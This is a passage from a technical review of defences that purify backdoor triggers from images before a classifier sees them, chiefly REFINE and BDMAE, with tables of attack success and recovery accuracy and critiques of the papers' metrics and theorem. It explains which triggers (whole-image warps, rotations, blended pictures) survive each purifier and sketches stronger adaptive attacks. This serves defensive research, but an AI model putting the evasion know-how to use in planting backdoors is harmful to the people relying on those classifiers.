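| BATT (rotation) | 92.48% / 90.54% | 1.21% | 72.46% |
| Label-consistent | 92.12% / 90.97% | 0.80% | 69.15% |
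| Adaptive-Patch | 91.34% / 90.30% | 0.81% | 62.94% |

On 50 classes of ImageNet, the attack success rate was also below 3% in all seven cases. Clean accuracy rose in only three of them, by less than one point, and fell by 4.53 points under PhysicalBA, although Chen and colleagues write that it improved on this dataset.

Removing the contrastive loss instead of the permutation hardly affected security. Attack success rates stayed below 2% for every attack except BATT, where the rate was 5.87%. Clean accuracy was 0.2 to 2.3 points lower than with the full method.

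On these figures, REFINE is the only purifier in Chen and colleagues' comparison that stops all seven attacks on both datasets, including Blended and label-consistent attacks that defeated BTI-DBF(P). But the permutation changes what the attack success rate measures.

In the three-class example, the attacker's label might be "cat" and the input a triggered picture of a ship. If the U-Net removes the trigger, the classifier outputs "dog" and the permutation turns this into "ship", the true label. If the trigger survives and works, the classifier outputs "cat" and the permutation turns this into "dog". That answer is wrong, but under the attack success rate it counts as a success for the defence because it isn't the attacker's label.

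This happens with every permutation REFINE can choose, because each one moves every label. Permuting the labels of the undefended WaNet classifier, without any U-Net, would cut the attack success rate from 99.97% to almost zero while leaving the trigger fully effective. The last column of the table therefore can't show how much of the improvement comes from removing triggers and how much from renaming the attacker's label.

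Recovery accuracy would distinguish the two, but Chen and colleagues do not report it. Some indirect evidence favours REFINE. In their BadNets plots, triggered images of one class lie among the clean images of that class after rewriting, and the rewritten pictures look alike with and without the trigger. The attack success rates also fit. REFINE misclassifies about 9.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images, so if the mistakes were spread evenly, each of the nine wrong labels would receive about 1.06% of the images. The average attack success rate in the table is 1.14%, roughly what we would expect if the trigger had no effect. A trigger that still controlled most answers would push the rate well below 1%.

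Independent tests of REFINE are scarce. A Chinese-language blog post from April 2025, *论文复现* ("Reproducing a Paper"), ran the published code against BadNets on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell from 91.4% to 90.2% and the attack success rate fell from 100% to 0.78%, in line with the original results. The code in the post also appears to count how often triggered images get the renamed version of the attacker's label, which is the missing number, but it does not print the count. The comparisons in *Lite-BD* and *SemPurify*, both from 2026, do not include REFINE.

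Renaming the attacker's label still helps somewhat, because an attacker who does not know the permutation cannot choose which wrong answer a surviving trigger produces. However, one query with a triggered image could reveal that answer.

### An attacker who knows about REFINE

Chen and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows how REFINE works. After planting the backdoor, this attacker continues training the classifier together with a U-Net and a random permutation of their own. The training minimises the ordinary backdoor loss plus a multiple of REFINE's loss. The attacker hopes that REFINE's loss will already be low when the defender starts, leaving the defender's training little to correct.

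The attack failed as measured by its success rate, which REFINE reduced from 100% to 0.98% on CIFAR-10 and 1.09% on ImageNet. The extra training also hurt the attacker by lowering the backdoored classifier's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 84.53%, compared with 91.74% for one with an ordinary backdoor. Chen and colleagues say the attack failed because the defender can choose a different permutation and train a different U-Net.

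This is a fairly weak test, because nothing in the attacker's loss favors triggers that survive the rewriting. A more direct attack would train the classifier to respond to triggered images after many different U-Nets had rewritten them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that REFINE has no theoretical guarantee and that a more advanced attack might get around it.

### The theorem about altered representations

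Chen and colleagues support the design with a theorem. For a classifier with K classes, it states that

mean of ‖F(x) − F(x̃)‖ ≤ 2α√K · W₁(μ, μ̃)

F(x) is the list of class probabilities for an image x, and x̃ is the same image after preprocessing. μ and μ̃ are the distributions of the classifier's internal representations of all the images before and after preprocessing. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the points of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. The factor α is larger when x̃ depends more on the particular image x.

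To disarm a trigger, a purifier must greatly change the prediction for a triggered image. According to the theorem, it can do so only by moving the representations. Chen and colleagues argue that existing purifiers keep the representations fixed to protect clean accuracy, which limits their effect on triggers. They argue that permuting the labels removes this constraint.

The inequality applies to one set of images at a time, and clean and triggered images are different sets, so it does not establish such a conflict. Suppose a purifier returned every clean image unchanged and replaced every triggered image with its clean original. Both sides of the inequality would be zero for the clean images and could be large for the triggered ones. The theorem allows this purifier, which would stop every attack and lose no clean accuracy.

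No one can build it because a real purifier has no information about which features belong to the trigger. Chen and colleagues' evidence for the conflict therefore comes from their experiment with two existing purifiers, in which stronger settings lowered both the attack success rate and clean accuracy.

The inequality is also false as stated. Suppose half the images show dogs and half show cats, and preprocessing replaces each dog with a random cat picture and each cat with a random dog picture. The collection of representations is the same as before, so W₁ is zero. Since α is 2 in this example, the right-hand side is zero, and the theorem implies that no prediction changes, but every prediction flips. For each pair of images, the proof picks the classes whose probabilities change most, then treats that choice as if it were the same for every pair.

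If an image's representation moves only slightly, its class probabilities can change only slightly. So a purifier must move the representations of triggered images, but this doesn't show that it must also move those of clean images.

### How much of the classifying does the U-Net do?

To satisfy the permutation, the U-Net has to turn dogs into images the classifier classifies as cats, and ships into images it classifies as dogs. It could do this by recognising the object and drawing a standard pattern for its class. The frozen classifier would then only have to tell ten patterns apart, and the U-Net would do most of the real classification.

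The U-Net's rewritten images contain nothing a person can recognise, yet those of the same class look alike. The contrastive loss directly trains the U-Net to produce this similarity, and the U-Net can't group images by class without identifying their class to some extent.

Clean accuracy can also rise far above the original classifier's. Chen and colleagues found that REFINE raised a vision transformer's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 66–69% to 73–80%, depending on the attack. Removing triggers cannot explain this gain, because clean images have none. Chen and colleagues attribute a smaller gain on ImageNet to the extra depth that the U-Net adds, which implies that the U-Net does some of the classifying.

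The U-Net's training labels may also have been more accurate than the term "pseudo-label" suggests. They were a classifier's predictions on the CIFAR-10 training set, which are usually more accurate than its predictions on new images because it learned from the training images' true labels. When the U-Net had only a tenth of that data, clean accuracy fell to about 78% on a classifier that had started above 90%. *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails* (2021) notes that an input program with too many parameters needs a large dataset to learn its task.

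Conventional reprogramming, which puts the same learned border around every image, classifies much less accurately. When Chen and colleagues replaced the U-Net with it, clean accuracy dropped to about 75%, and the WaNet attack still succeeded 25.76% of the time.

None of this measures the U-Net's contribution exactly, and REFINE has no control that tests the U-Net without the classifier. *Cross-modal Adversarial Reprogramming* (2021) included such a control when it reprogrammed image classifiers to process text and gene sequences. It replaced the classifier with a linear layer and tested how well the input transformation could then solve the task. Reprogrammed untrained vision transformers gave the highest accuracy on one of its tasks, classifying film reviews, so a reprogrammed system can work well without using anything the frozen network has learned.

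If the U-Net does most of the classifying, this may improve security, because the U-Net trained only on clean images and could not have learned to associate the trigger with a label. But the defender may then have little reason to keep the backdoored classifier.

Chen and colleagues' own black-box experiment includes a comparison that bears on this. To train the U-Net without access to the classifier's gradients, they first trained a new classifier, the surrogate, to imitate the backdoored one's confidence scores on clean images. They used it as a stand-in during training and then attached the finished U-Net to the original classifier. They also measured the surrogate by itself, with no purifier. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate:

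| Attack | Surrogate alone | Original classifier with REFINE |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.20% / 1.24% | 88.17% / 0.36% |
| Blended | 90.69% / 2.23% | 87.75% / 0.18% |
| WaNet | 90.92% / 99.84% | 87.44% / 0.04% |
| PhysicalBA | 92.21% / 2.56% | 89.84% / 2.23% |
| BATT (rotation) | 92.76% / 4.30% | 89.21% / 3.72% |
| Label-consistent | 91.53% / 1.11% | 88.69% / 1.05% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 90.36% / 1.57% | 87.91% / 0.44% |

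For six of the seven attacks, the surrogate did not have the backdoor, and its clean accuracy was 2.4 to 3.6 points higher than REFINE's. In those cases, a defender could replace the original classifier with the surrogate and would not need the U-Net or the permutation.

WaNet is the exception, because its backdoor passed into the surrogate almost intact. With REFINE, its attack success rate is only 0.04%. At this level of clean accuracy, ordinary mistakes alone should give the attacker's label to about 1.4% of images. The much lower rate could mean that few images happen to resemble the target class after rewriting. The test would also give this result if WaNet's trigger still worked on nearly every image and the permutation had only changed the label it produces.

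## How does a masked autoencoder find and repaint an unknown trigger?

REFINE rewrites the whole image with a U-Net trained for one classifier. Blind Defense with Masked AutoEncoder (BDMAE), by Sun and colleagues, instead tries to repaint only the part of the image that holds the trigger, and it uses a public model without further training. To find that part, BDMAE hides pieces of the image, fills them in and checks whether the label changes. Unlike Februus, it doesn't need the classifier's gradients, so a black-box defender can use it.

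Sun and colleagues first published the method in March 2023. The steps and settings below come from the October 2023 version, which uses the same algorithm. A later version has "for Local Attacks" in its title, but the earlier versions already include this limit in their text.

### Predicting hidden patches from visible ones

A masked autoencoder divides a 224 × 224 pixel image into a 14 × 14 grid of squares, called tokens, each 16 pixels wide. During training, a random mask hides 75% of the tokens (147 of 196). An encoder processes the 49 visible tokens, and a decoder uses the result to predict the hidden pixels. To do this well, the network has to learn what photographs generally look like, for example that a dog with one visible ear probably has another.

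Like the generator in Februus, a masked autoencoder receives no information from the hidden region. If the mask covers the whole trigger, the model can reproduce the trigger only if it is predictable from the visible tokens, which is unlikely when the trigger is unrelated to the rest of the image.

This argument fails if part of the trigger stays visible, because the network may then complete the pattern as it would complete a partly hidden ear. It is also weaker when the trigger fits the scene. A network trained on many portraits might paint glasses on a face, though probably not the pair the attacker used as the trigger.

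A high masking ratio makes a random mask more likely to cover the whole trigger. If a trigger touches four tokens and the mask hides each token independently, a 75% mask covers all four tokens 32% of the time, compared with only 6% for a 50% mask. The high ratio is useful only because the restored picture usually still shows the same object, even with three quarters of it repainted.

### From a small image to the grid and back

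BDMAE enlarges or shrinks each image x to 224 × 224 pixels, hides the tokens selected by a mask m, lets the masked autoencoder fill them in, and resizes the result to the original size. If x̄ is this result and m̃ is the mask at the original size, the restoration is

x̃ = (1 − m̃) · x + m̃ · x̄

This is the attacker's blending formula with the network's prediction in place of the trigger pattern. The visible parts come straight from the original image, so resizing doesn't blur them.

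On a CIFAR-10 image, which is 32 pixels wide, a token is about 2.3 pixels wide. A 2 × 2 trigger in the corner fits inside one token, but a 3 × 3 trigger in the same corner touches four. On an ImageNet photograph resized to 224 × 224, either trigger can fit inside a single token.

The grid also greatly narrows the search for the trigger, since the defender scores 196 tokens instead of about 50,000 pixels. But there are still 2¹⁹⁶ possible masks, too many to try. BDMAE starts with 25 random masks, in five groups of five, and uses the resulting restorations in two ways.

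### The image-based score

One way to find a trigger is to look for places where the restored image differs from the original. A single restoration can't show this everywhere, because its visible tokens are copies of the original. BDMAE therefore combines the five restorations in each group:

fused image = Σ (m̃ᵢ · x̃ᵢ) / Σ m̃ᵢ

The sums run over the five masks, and the formula averages only the pixels that the network painted. If the masks were independent, about one group in six would leave at least one token visible all five times, and the formula would have nothing to average for that token. Sun and colleagues adjust the sampling so that every token is hidden at least once.

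They then compare the fused image with the original using the structural similarity index (SSIM), a standard measure of image quality. SSIM compares small windows of the two images. If μ is the average brightness in a window, σ² the variance and σₓᵧ the covariance between the two images, then

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero, usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 when brightness runs from 0 to 1. Identical windows have an SSIM of 1. The value falls when the windows differ in brightness, contrast, or the placement of light and dark pixels, and it can go as low as −1.

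BDMAE resizes the map of SSIM values to the 14 × 14 grid. The image-based score of a token is 1 − SSIM, averaged over the five groups. These invented windows of four pixels show how the score behaves:

| | Original | Restored | SSIM | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle shading | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.45, 0.5, 0.55, 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Checkerboard trigger | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
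| Middle of a plain white sticker | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Grass | 0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

The checkerboard gets a high score, as intended. But the grass scores almost as high, because the network can predict that there is grass but not where each blade goes. The image-based score therefore marks any fine detail that the network can't reproduce, whether or not it is part of a trigger. On a large plain sticker, it may mark mainly the edges and miss the middle, where the only difference is in brightness.

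### The label-based score

The other score uses the classifier. BDMAE asks for the label of the original image and of each of the 25 restorations. If a restoration gets a different label, the mask may have removed the trigger, so every token it hid becomes more suspicious:

label-based score = (1/25) · Σ m · [label changed]

Here m is 1 if the mask hid the token, the bracket is 1 if the label changed, and each is 0 otherwise. For example, if 20 of the 25 masks hid a token and the label changed in 8 of those 20 cases, the token's score is 8/25 = 0.32.

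An idealised calculation shows how well this separates the trigger from its surroundings. Suppose the trigger covers k tokens, the label changes only when a mask hides all of them, and each mask hides every token independently with probability 0.75. The label changes with probability 0.75ᵏ. A trigger token is always hidden when that happens, so its expected score is 0.75ᵏ. Any other token is hidden in only three quarters of those cases, so its expected score is 0.75ᵏ⁺¹.

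The last column shows how many harmless tokens would, on average, be hidden every time the label changed and therefore tie with the trigger:

| Tokens in trigger | Score of a trigger token | Score of another token | Gap | Harmless tokens that tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 24 |
| 9 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 116 |

The 25 masks are almost enough to identify a one-token trigger. With a nine-token trigger, the label changes in only about two of the 25 tries, and more than half of the grid ties for the highest score. Large triggers therefore need the image-based score, which doesn't require any one mask to hide the whole trigger.

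Real backdoors can be easier or harder to find than this calculation suggests. Some triggers stop working when only part of them is hidden, which would make them easier to find. But a restoration can also change the label simply because the classifier misclassifies the repainted object, even in a clean image. This raises the scores of harmless tokens.

### Ten rounds of refinement

Both scores are noisy at this stage. BDMAE improves each separately over ten rounds, using masks that concentrate on the most suspicious tokens.

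BDMAE first chooses L, the number of tokens to examine. For the image-based score, L is the number of tokens that score at least 0.2. For the label-based score, L is the sum of all the scores. In each round, BDMAE hides half of these L tokens.

The selection favours high scores and tokens next to each other, since triggers are usually continuous. It starts with the highest-scoring token and repeatedly adds the one with the largest value of

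(score + 0.5 · [adjacent to a chosen token]) · σ

The bracket is 1 for a token that shares an edge with one already chosen, and σ is a new random number between 0 and 1 drawn for each token. A token that has a score of 0.3 and borders a chosen one is therefore treated as if it scored 0.8, but the random factor can still cause a different token to be chosen.

BDMAE then restores the hidden half and classifies the resulting image. If the label differs from the original one, BDMAE raises the score of every hidden candidate by 0.05 and lowers that of every visible candidate by 0.05. If the label stays the same, it lowers the hidden candidates' scores and raises the visible ones' by the same amount. The average score stays constant because the halves are equal in size.

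If a trigger fits in one token, hiding it changes the label and raises the scores of the hidden half, while leaving it visible keeps the label the same and raises the scores of the visible half. The trigger token's score therefore rises every round, for a total of 0.5 after ten rounds. A harmless candidate's score rises only when it is in the same half as the trigger, so if the halves are random, it typically ends up about 0.16 above or below where it started.

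A larger trigger causes trouble when it is split between the two halves. The visible part keeps the backdoor working, so the label doesn't change and the hidden part of the trigger loses 0.05. Under the same idealised assumptions as before, the expected rise over ten rounds is:

| Tokens in trigger | Tokens assigned to halves at random | Trigger always in one half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
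| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.50 |

With four tokens assigned at random, the rise is smaller than the typical drift of a harmless token. Choosing adjacent tokens makes the trigger more likely to stay together, which moves the result towards the last column.

Sun and colleagues found that removing the bonus for adjacent tokens lowered performance against the input-aware attack, whose triggers on CIFAR-10 are irregular curves. A bonus of 0.5 worked fairly well on all four tasks they tried. The method doesn't strictly require a continuous trigger, though. In one example, a traffic sign had a checkerboard in each corner, and after ten rounds the image-based score was high at all four.

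Refinement targets the backdoor more than visible oddities. In one of the paper's examples, a red line and a blue line cross a picture of a dog. The purified image keeps the blue line but not the red one, and the classifier labels it correctly.

The label-based score also works poorly for large triggers. Random masks rarely disable a nine-token trigger, so the scores are low everywhere and, in the idealised calculation, add up to only about 11. BDMAE then hides five or six candidates per round, too few to cover the trigger even if it chooses them perfectly.

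The same rule is helpful on clean images. Their labels seldom change, so L is small and refinement affects few tokens.

### Repainting the suspicious tokens

BDMAE averages the two refined scores and hides every token whose average reaches a threshold. The best threshold varies with the trigger and the image, and a blind defender has no triggered images to tune it on. BDMAE therefore restores the image five times, with thresholds of 0.60, 0.55, 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40, and fuses the results with the same formula as before. Tokens that score below 0.40 keep their original pixels.

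| Final score of token | Restorations that hide it | Pixels in the purified image |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | All five | Average of five predictions |
| 0.47 | The last two | Average of two predictions |
| 0.30 | None | Original |

The system returns the classifier's label for this fused image. If no token reaches 0.40, the image is unchanged and keeps its original label. The method can therefore leave some clean images alone, even though it doesn't know whether an image is compromised.

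If more than a quarter of the tokens reach the lowest threshold, BDMAE raises all five thresholds in small steps until that is no longer true, because a trigger shouldn't dominate the image. Sun and colleagues added this rule because scores tend to be higher on detailed images, such as those in ImageNet. The rule limits the damage to a clean image, but it also prevents BDMAE from fully repainting a trigger that covers more than a quarter of the grid.

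### Do both scores help?

Sun and colleagues tested each score without the other. These are the CIFAR-10 results for square triggers, using the smaller of two masked autoencoders. Each cell gives recovery accuracy, then attack success rate:

| Trigger | Image-based score only | Label-based score only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1, coloured | 73.4% / 20.0% | 91.0% / 0.5% | 90.7% / 0.6% |
| 1 × 1, white | 86.4% / 6.4% | 90.4% / 1.4% | 90.3% / 1.5% |
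| 2 × 2, coloured | 91.0% / 1.1% | 91.4% / 0.9% | 91.5% / 0.5% |
| 2 × 2, white | 84.2% / 8.4% | 90.1% / 1.5% | 90.0% / 1.5% |
| 3 × 3, coloured | 90.1% / 2.9% | 91.0% / 1.7% | 92.1% / 0.5% |
| 3 × 3, white | 84.1% / 8.1% | 90.2% / 0.8% | 90.5% / 0.8% |

The label-based score did better than the image-based one in every row, and adding the image-based score to it changed recovery accuracy by at most about one point. Combining the scores raised accuracy on clean images by 0.8 to 1.2 points over the label-based score alone.

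The picture was similar on German traffic signs, where the combination's recovery accuracy was within two points of the label-based score's, sometimes above and sometimes below. (These figures come from the March 2023 version. The October version prints results for Februus in the rows for the separate scores, apparently by mistake.)

The image-based score worsened the results on ImageNet photographs. The results below are for a 100-class classifier, with a small picture as the trigger, using the larger masked autoencoder. Each cell gives clean accuracy, recovery accuracy and attack success rate. Without a defence, clean accuracy was 82.4%.

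| Score | Fixed thresholds | Adaptive thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Image-based only | 54.2% / 47.9% / 16.4% | 68.9% / 46.4% / 31.8% |
| Label-based only | 71.9% / 76.3% / 0.1% | 73.2% / 76.3% / 0.1% |
| Both | 62.9% / 61.0% / 0.5% | 69.4% / 71.4% / 0.4% |

With adaptive thresholds, dropping the image-based score would have raised clean accuracy by 3.8 points and recovery accuracy by 4.9. The grass example suggests that this score leads BDMAE to repaint parts of the object, because these photographs are full of detail that the masked autoencoder can't predict.

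Raising the thresholds limited this damage, improving the combination by 6.5 points on clean images and 10.4 on triggered ones. But with the image-based score alone, it also nearly doubled the attack success rate, presumably because it left more of the trigger in place.

The argument for keeping the image-based score is that it helps with larger triggers. On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues found that the label-based score did worse as a checkerboard trigger grew, because random masks could no longer remove it completely. The image-based score did poorly on a single-pixel trigger, but combining the two scores worked at every size they tried. A blind defender doesn't know the trigger's size and so can't choose the better score in advance. On detailed photographs, using both scores lowers accuracy by several points.

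### How many masks and rounds are enough?

The image-based score hardly changed after two groups of random masks, since different restorations produce similar SSIM maps. The label-based score needed more groups, because each mask contributes only a yes or a no. Sun and colleagues chose five groups and ten rounds of refinement. On faces, more groups or more rounds raised accuracy further, but they judged these settings good enough there too.

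To test what refinement adds, BDMAE's designers replaced the five thresholds with a single fixed one and varied it from 0.1 to 0.9 on three randomly chosen tasks per dataset. Without refinement, only a narrow range of thresholds worked well, and it differed from task to task. Refinement widened the range, so the same settings could work for different attacks. The wider range matters more for BDMAE than for Februus, whose designers could tune the threshold on labelled images.

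### The cost of one label

Sun and colleagues have published their code, but they don't give a running time for the method. The algorithm itself shows how much work one image takes:

| Step | Restorations | Classifier queries |
|---|---|---|
| Label the original image | 0 | 1 |
| Try 25 random masks | 25 | 25 |
| Refine two scores for ten rounds each | 20 | 20 |
| Apply five thresholds | 5 | 0 |
| Label the purified image | 0 | 1 |
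| Total | 50 | 47 |

A defender has to do this computation for every image, clean or triggered, because the defender doesn't know which images are triggered. An autoencoder placed in front of the classifier needs one reconstruction and one query per image, but it has to be trained first.

The 25 random masks can be processed in parallel, and so can the five final restorations. But each round of refinement uses the scores from the previous round, so the ten rounds must run in order. Even with unlimited hardware, the defender has to wait for about 12 successive outputs from the classifier, which could be a problem for a car approaching a stop sign.

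*Lite-BD* did not time BDMAE, but its timings of other black-box purifiers give a rough idea of the computing time involved. ZIP and SampDetox, which both restore images with diffusion models, took 1.70 and 6.17 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, while the faster version of Lite-BD took 0.05 seconds. For a customer of a cloud service, the number of queries may matter more than the computing time. If the service charges for each prediction, BDMAE makes every label 47 times as expensive.

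## Which triggers does masked-autoencoder restoration remove?

BDMAE removes most triggers that fit in a few tokens but fails against nearly all triggers that cover the whole image. Sun and colleagues tested only local triggers, so the evidence about whole-image triggers comes from later work by other researchers.

### Patches and icons

Sun and colleagues first tested BadNets attacks. On CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, the triggers were white or coloured squares one to three pixels wide. On faces they were icons 15 pixels wide, including social media logos, and on ImageNet photographs they were both squares and icons. The table shows the average over all triggers for each dataset. The best recovery accuracy a purifier could achieve is roughly the classifier's clean accuracy without a defence.

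| Dataset | Clean accuracy, no defence | Recovery, no defence | Recovery, smaller masked autoencoder | Recovery, larger one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3% | 0.9% | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| German traffic signs | 98.5% | 1.4% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| VGGFace2 | 95.5% | 0.0% | 92.0% | 91.8% |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | 89.5% | 9.7% | 81.1% | 83.7% |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | 84.0% | 0.5% | 70.1% | 76.1% |
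| ImageNet, 100 classes | 82.3% | 0.2% | 67.9% | 73.9% |

With the larger model, BDMAE comes within 2.5 points of the ceiling on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, but falls 8.4 points short on the 100-class ImageNet subset. Most of that gap comes from ordinary classification mistakes on repainted photographs. Surviving triggers explain little of it, because in the earlier test of the separate scores, almost no images with one of the icons still got the attacker's label. Both masked autoencoders had trained on ImageNet, so unfamiliar images don't explain the gap either.

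Results varied by trigger, which the averages don't show. On ten-class ImageNet, a single coloured pixel succeeded only 49.6% of the time before purification, but still succeeded 10.9% of the time afterwards. Two of the icons succeeded at least 99% of the time before purification and 1.4% or less afterwards. On traffic signs, recovery accuracy was 98.3% for a 3 × 3 coloured square and 91.8% for a white one, perhaps because white areas also occur naturally in these photographs. On faces, one of the five icons had a lower recovery accuracy than the rest, at 87.0%.

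The choice of classifier mattered less. With three different architectures on faces, the attack success rate after purification was between 2.2% and 4.6%.

PatchCleanser, which moves two rectangular masks over the image and checks whether the label changes, recovered only 43.9% of the CIFAR-10 labels. A variant recovered 86.1% but lowered clean accuracy to 57.6%. DiffPure, which adds noise to the whole image and removes it with a diffusion model, left an attack success rate of about 16% on 500 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 0.7% for BDMAE with the larger model.

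### Scattered and faint local triggers

Sun and colleagues also tested three attacks with more difficult triggers. The label-consistent attack puts a 3 × 3 checkerboard in each corner, so no single small rectangle covers the trigger. BDMAE can still handle this trigger because it scores every token separately. On traffic signs, recovery accuracy was at least 93% with the larger model.

The input-aware attack was harder to remove. On CIFAR-10, BDMAE cut its success rate from 98.4% to 10.5% with the smaller masked autoencoder and 13.0% with the larger one. On traffic signs, where the triggers are coloured patches instead of thin curves, it cut the rate from 98.7% to 21.4% with the smaller model and 27.4% with the larger one.

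The larger model did worse on both datasets, though it usually restores pictures better. One possible reason is that a better restorer is also better at completing a partly visible curve or patch.

The third attack is the faint corner patch that Sun and colleagues call "Blended". BDMAE had no clear advantage here over ShrinkPad's much simpler shrinking and padding, which did better against the faint patch on ten-class ImageNet and about as well against the input-aware attack on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives recovery accuracy, then attack success rate:

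| Defence | Input-aware, CIFAR-10 | Faint patch, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% / 98.4% | 28.4% / 68.4% |
| BDMAE, smaller model | 81.8% / 10.5% | 68.0% / 17.3% |
| BDMAE, larger model | 80.0% / 13.0% | 73.1% / 14.3% |
| ShrinkPad, weak setting | 64.5% / 28.8% | 83.3% / 4.8% |
| ShrinkPad, strong setting | 80.6% / 7.1% | 80.3% / 5.4% |

Sun and colleagues write that ShrinkPad and blurring "happen to be suitable choices" for the faint patch. But ShrinkPad is less consistent than BDMAE. Its weak setting recovered only 1.4% of labels under the label-consistent attack on CIFAR-10, and even its strong setting left the input-aware attack on traffic signs with a success rate of 32.5%. A blind defender cannot know in advance which setting suits the trigger, so BDMAE's steadier results have some value even where ShrinkPad does better.

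### An independent test with global triggers

Chen and colleagues tested BDMAE as a baseline for REFINE, their own whole-image purifier. They included three attacks that change the whole image: Blended, WaNet and BATT. The third purifier, ZIP, blurs the image and restores it with a diffusion model. These are the attack success rates after each purifier, first on CIFAR-10 and then on 50 classes of ImageNet.

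| Attack | BDMAE | ShrinkPad | ZIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.18% / 3.51% | 13.37% / 2.65% | 19.06% / 11.43% |
| PhysicalBA | 3.76% / 8.98% | 13.67% / 56.73% | 25.24% / 17.63% |
| Label-consistent | 4.62% / 10.65% | 9.61% / 0.86% | 90.08% / 77.02% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 10.30% / 69.40% | 9.34% / 6.37% | 78.49% / 94.57% |
| Blended | 84.80% / 96.08% | 5.94% / 24.53% | 3.72% / 92.98% |
| WaNet | 99.92% / 94.82% | 34.79% / 40.12% | 7.58% / 0.82% |
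| BATT (rotation) | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 98.89% / 98.57% |

The BadNets and label-consistent rows support Sun and colleagues' claims about patches. Recovery accuracy is again missing, but this hardly matters for WaNet and BATT, because they still succeed on nearly every image, so almost none can be classified correctly.

BDMAE fails on rotation and WaNet triggers because they alter the whole image, so there is no small region to find. When BDMAE hides most of a rotated traffic sign, the masked autoencoder fills in the hidden parts at the same tilt as the visible ones. The restoration resembles the input and the rotation still activates the backdoor. BDMAE's scores for changes in the image and in the predicted label therefore both stay low, and it repaints little, if anything. The same happens with WaNet, whose warp is present in every visible token.

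When the trigger is a picture blended across the whole image, hiding tokens removes part of it, so the label may sometimes change. But the changes don't show where the trigger is. Suppose the label changes for 10 of the 25 random masks, regardless of which tokens they hide. On average, a token is hidden in three quarters of those 10 cases, so every token gets a label-based score of about 7.5/25 = 0.30, and refinement has no contrast to sharpen. Even if the scores were high everywhere, BDMAE's limit on repainting would leave at least 147 of the 196 tokens unchanged, with the trigger still in them.

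The partial removal may explain why Blended succeeded less often than WaNet on CIFAR-10, though the size of the effect depends on the classifier. When Chen and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 tests with three other architectures, Blended's success rate after BDMAE ranged from 51.03% to 96.17%. BATT's was at least 99.97% with all three. WaNet's was above 96% with two of them but dropped to 43.71% with a vision transformer, which the mechanism alone doesn't predict.

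The two papers' results for "Blended" differ so much because the triggers are different. Sun and colleagues' trigger is a patch of 15 × 15 pixels, which covers 0.45% of a 224 × 224 photograph and touches at most four tokens. Chen and colleagues blended a Hello Kitty picture into the entire image at a strength of 10%. BDMAE can locate the small patch but not the full-image trigger.

Small triggers can also survive BDMAE. On ImageNet, it reduced Adaptive-Patch's success rate only from 93.20% to 69.40%, and Chen and colleagues do not explain why. The detail in the photographs can't be the whole reason, since BDMAE stopped BadNets on the same dataset. ShrinkPad reduced Adaptive-Patch's success rate to 6.37%, so the trigger was easy to disrupt, which suggests that BDMAE had trouble finding it.

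### Would transforming the whole image first help?

For attacks that cover the whole image, Sun and colleagues suggest applying a transformation before BDMAE, citing ZIP, but leave this for future work. Chen and colleagues ran BDMAE alone, and it was also run alone in a later re-test on vision-language models. There seems to be no published test of the combination.

Judging by their separate results on CIFAR-10, ZIP and BDMAE together might stop six of the seven attacks if each kept its strengths. ZIP did well against Blended and WaNet, where BDMAE failed, and BDMAE did well against the label-consistent attack and fairly well against Adaptive-Patch, where ZIP failed. BATT would probably survive because neither blurring nor repainting turns the picture upright.

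Combining ZIP with BDMAE looks less promising on ImageNet. After ZIP, Blended still had a success rate of 92.98% and Adaptive-Patch 94.57%, so both methods fail on the same attacks. ShrinkPad would be a better choice to combine with BDMAE on this dataset, though WaNet would still have a success rate of about 40% after the first step.

The steps could also interfere with each other. If the transformation has partly disabled a trigger, BDMAE's starting label may be neither the true class nor the attacker's target, and a change from that label would reveal little about where the trigger is. The transformation could also spread a small patch over neighbouring tokens, making it harder for one random mask to cover. Only an experiment can show how much these problems matter.

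A defense can also match the purification strategy to each poisoned image. *SemPurify* (2026) describes BDFirewall, which does this using three tiers of detection. *SemPurify* itself extracts information about an image's meaning at several levels and uses it to guide the restoration, aiming to preserve details that diffusion-based purifiers such as ZIP can alter.

### Newer purifiers for unknown triggers

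*Lite-BD* also aims to remove triggers of any size. It lists being limited to local triggers as one of the weaknesses of existing black-box purifiers. It cites BDMAE, but its experiments compare the method only with ShrinkPad, ZIP and SampDetox.

Lite-BD's design came from a small trial of ten image operations against five attacks, using 100 CIFAR-10 images for each. Shrinking an image to half size and enlarging it again reduced attack success the most. Ordinary enlargement blurs the image, so Lite-BD uses a super-resolution network, which has learned to add plausible sharp detail to small images. Like a masked autoencoder, this network is unlikely to restore the trigger.

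Lite-BD then runs the classifier on the new image. It treats a changed label as a sign of a disrupted trigger and keeps the new image. If the label stays the same, it splits the image into frequency bands, from smooth shading to fine texture, and removes one band at a time. If removing a band changes the label, Lite-BD uses that version. If this happens for several bands, it uses the version without the highest-frequency one, because fine texture matters least to the object. If no removal changes the label, it treats the image as clean and returns the original.

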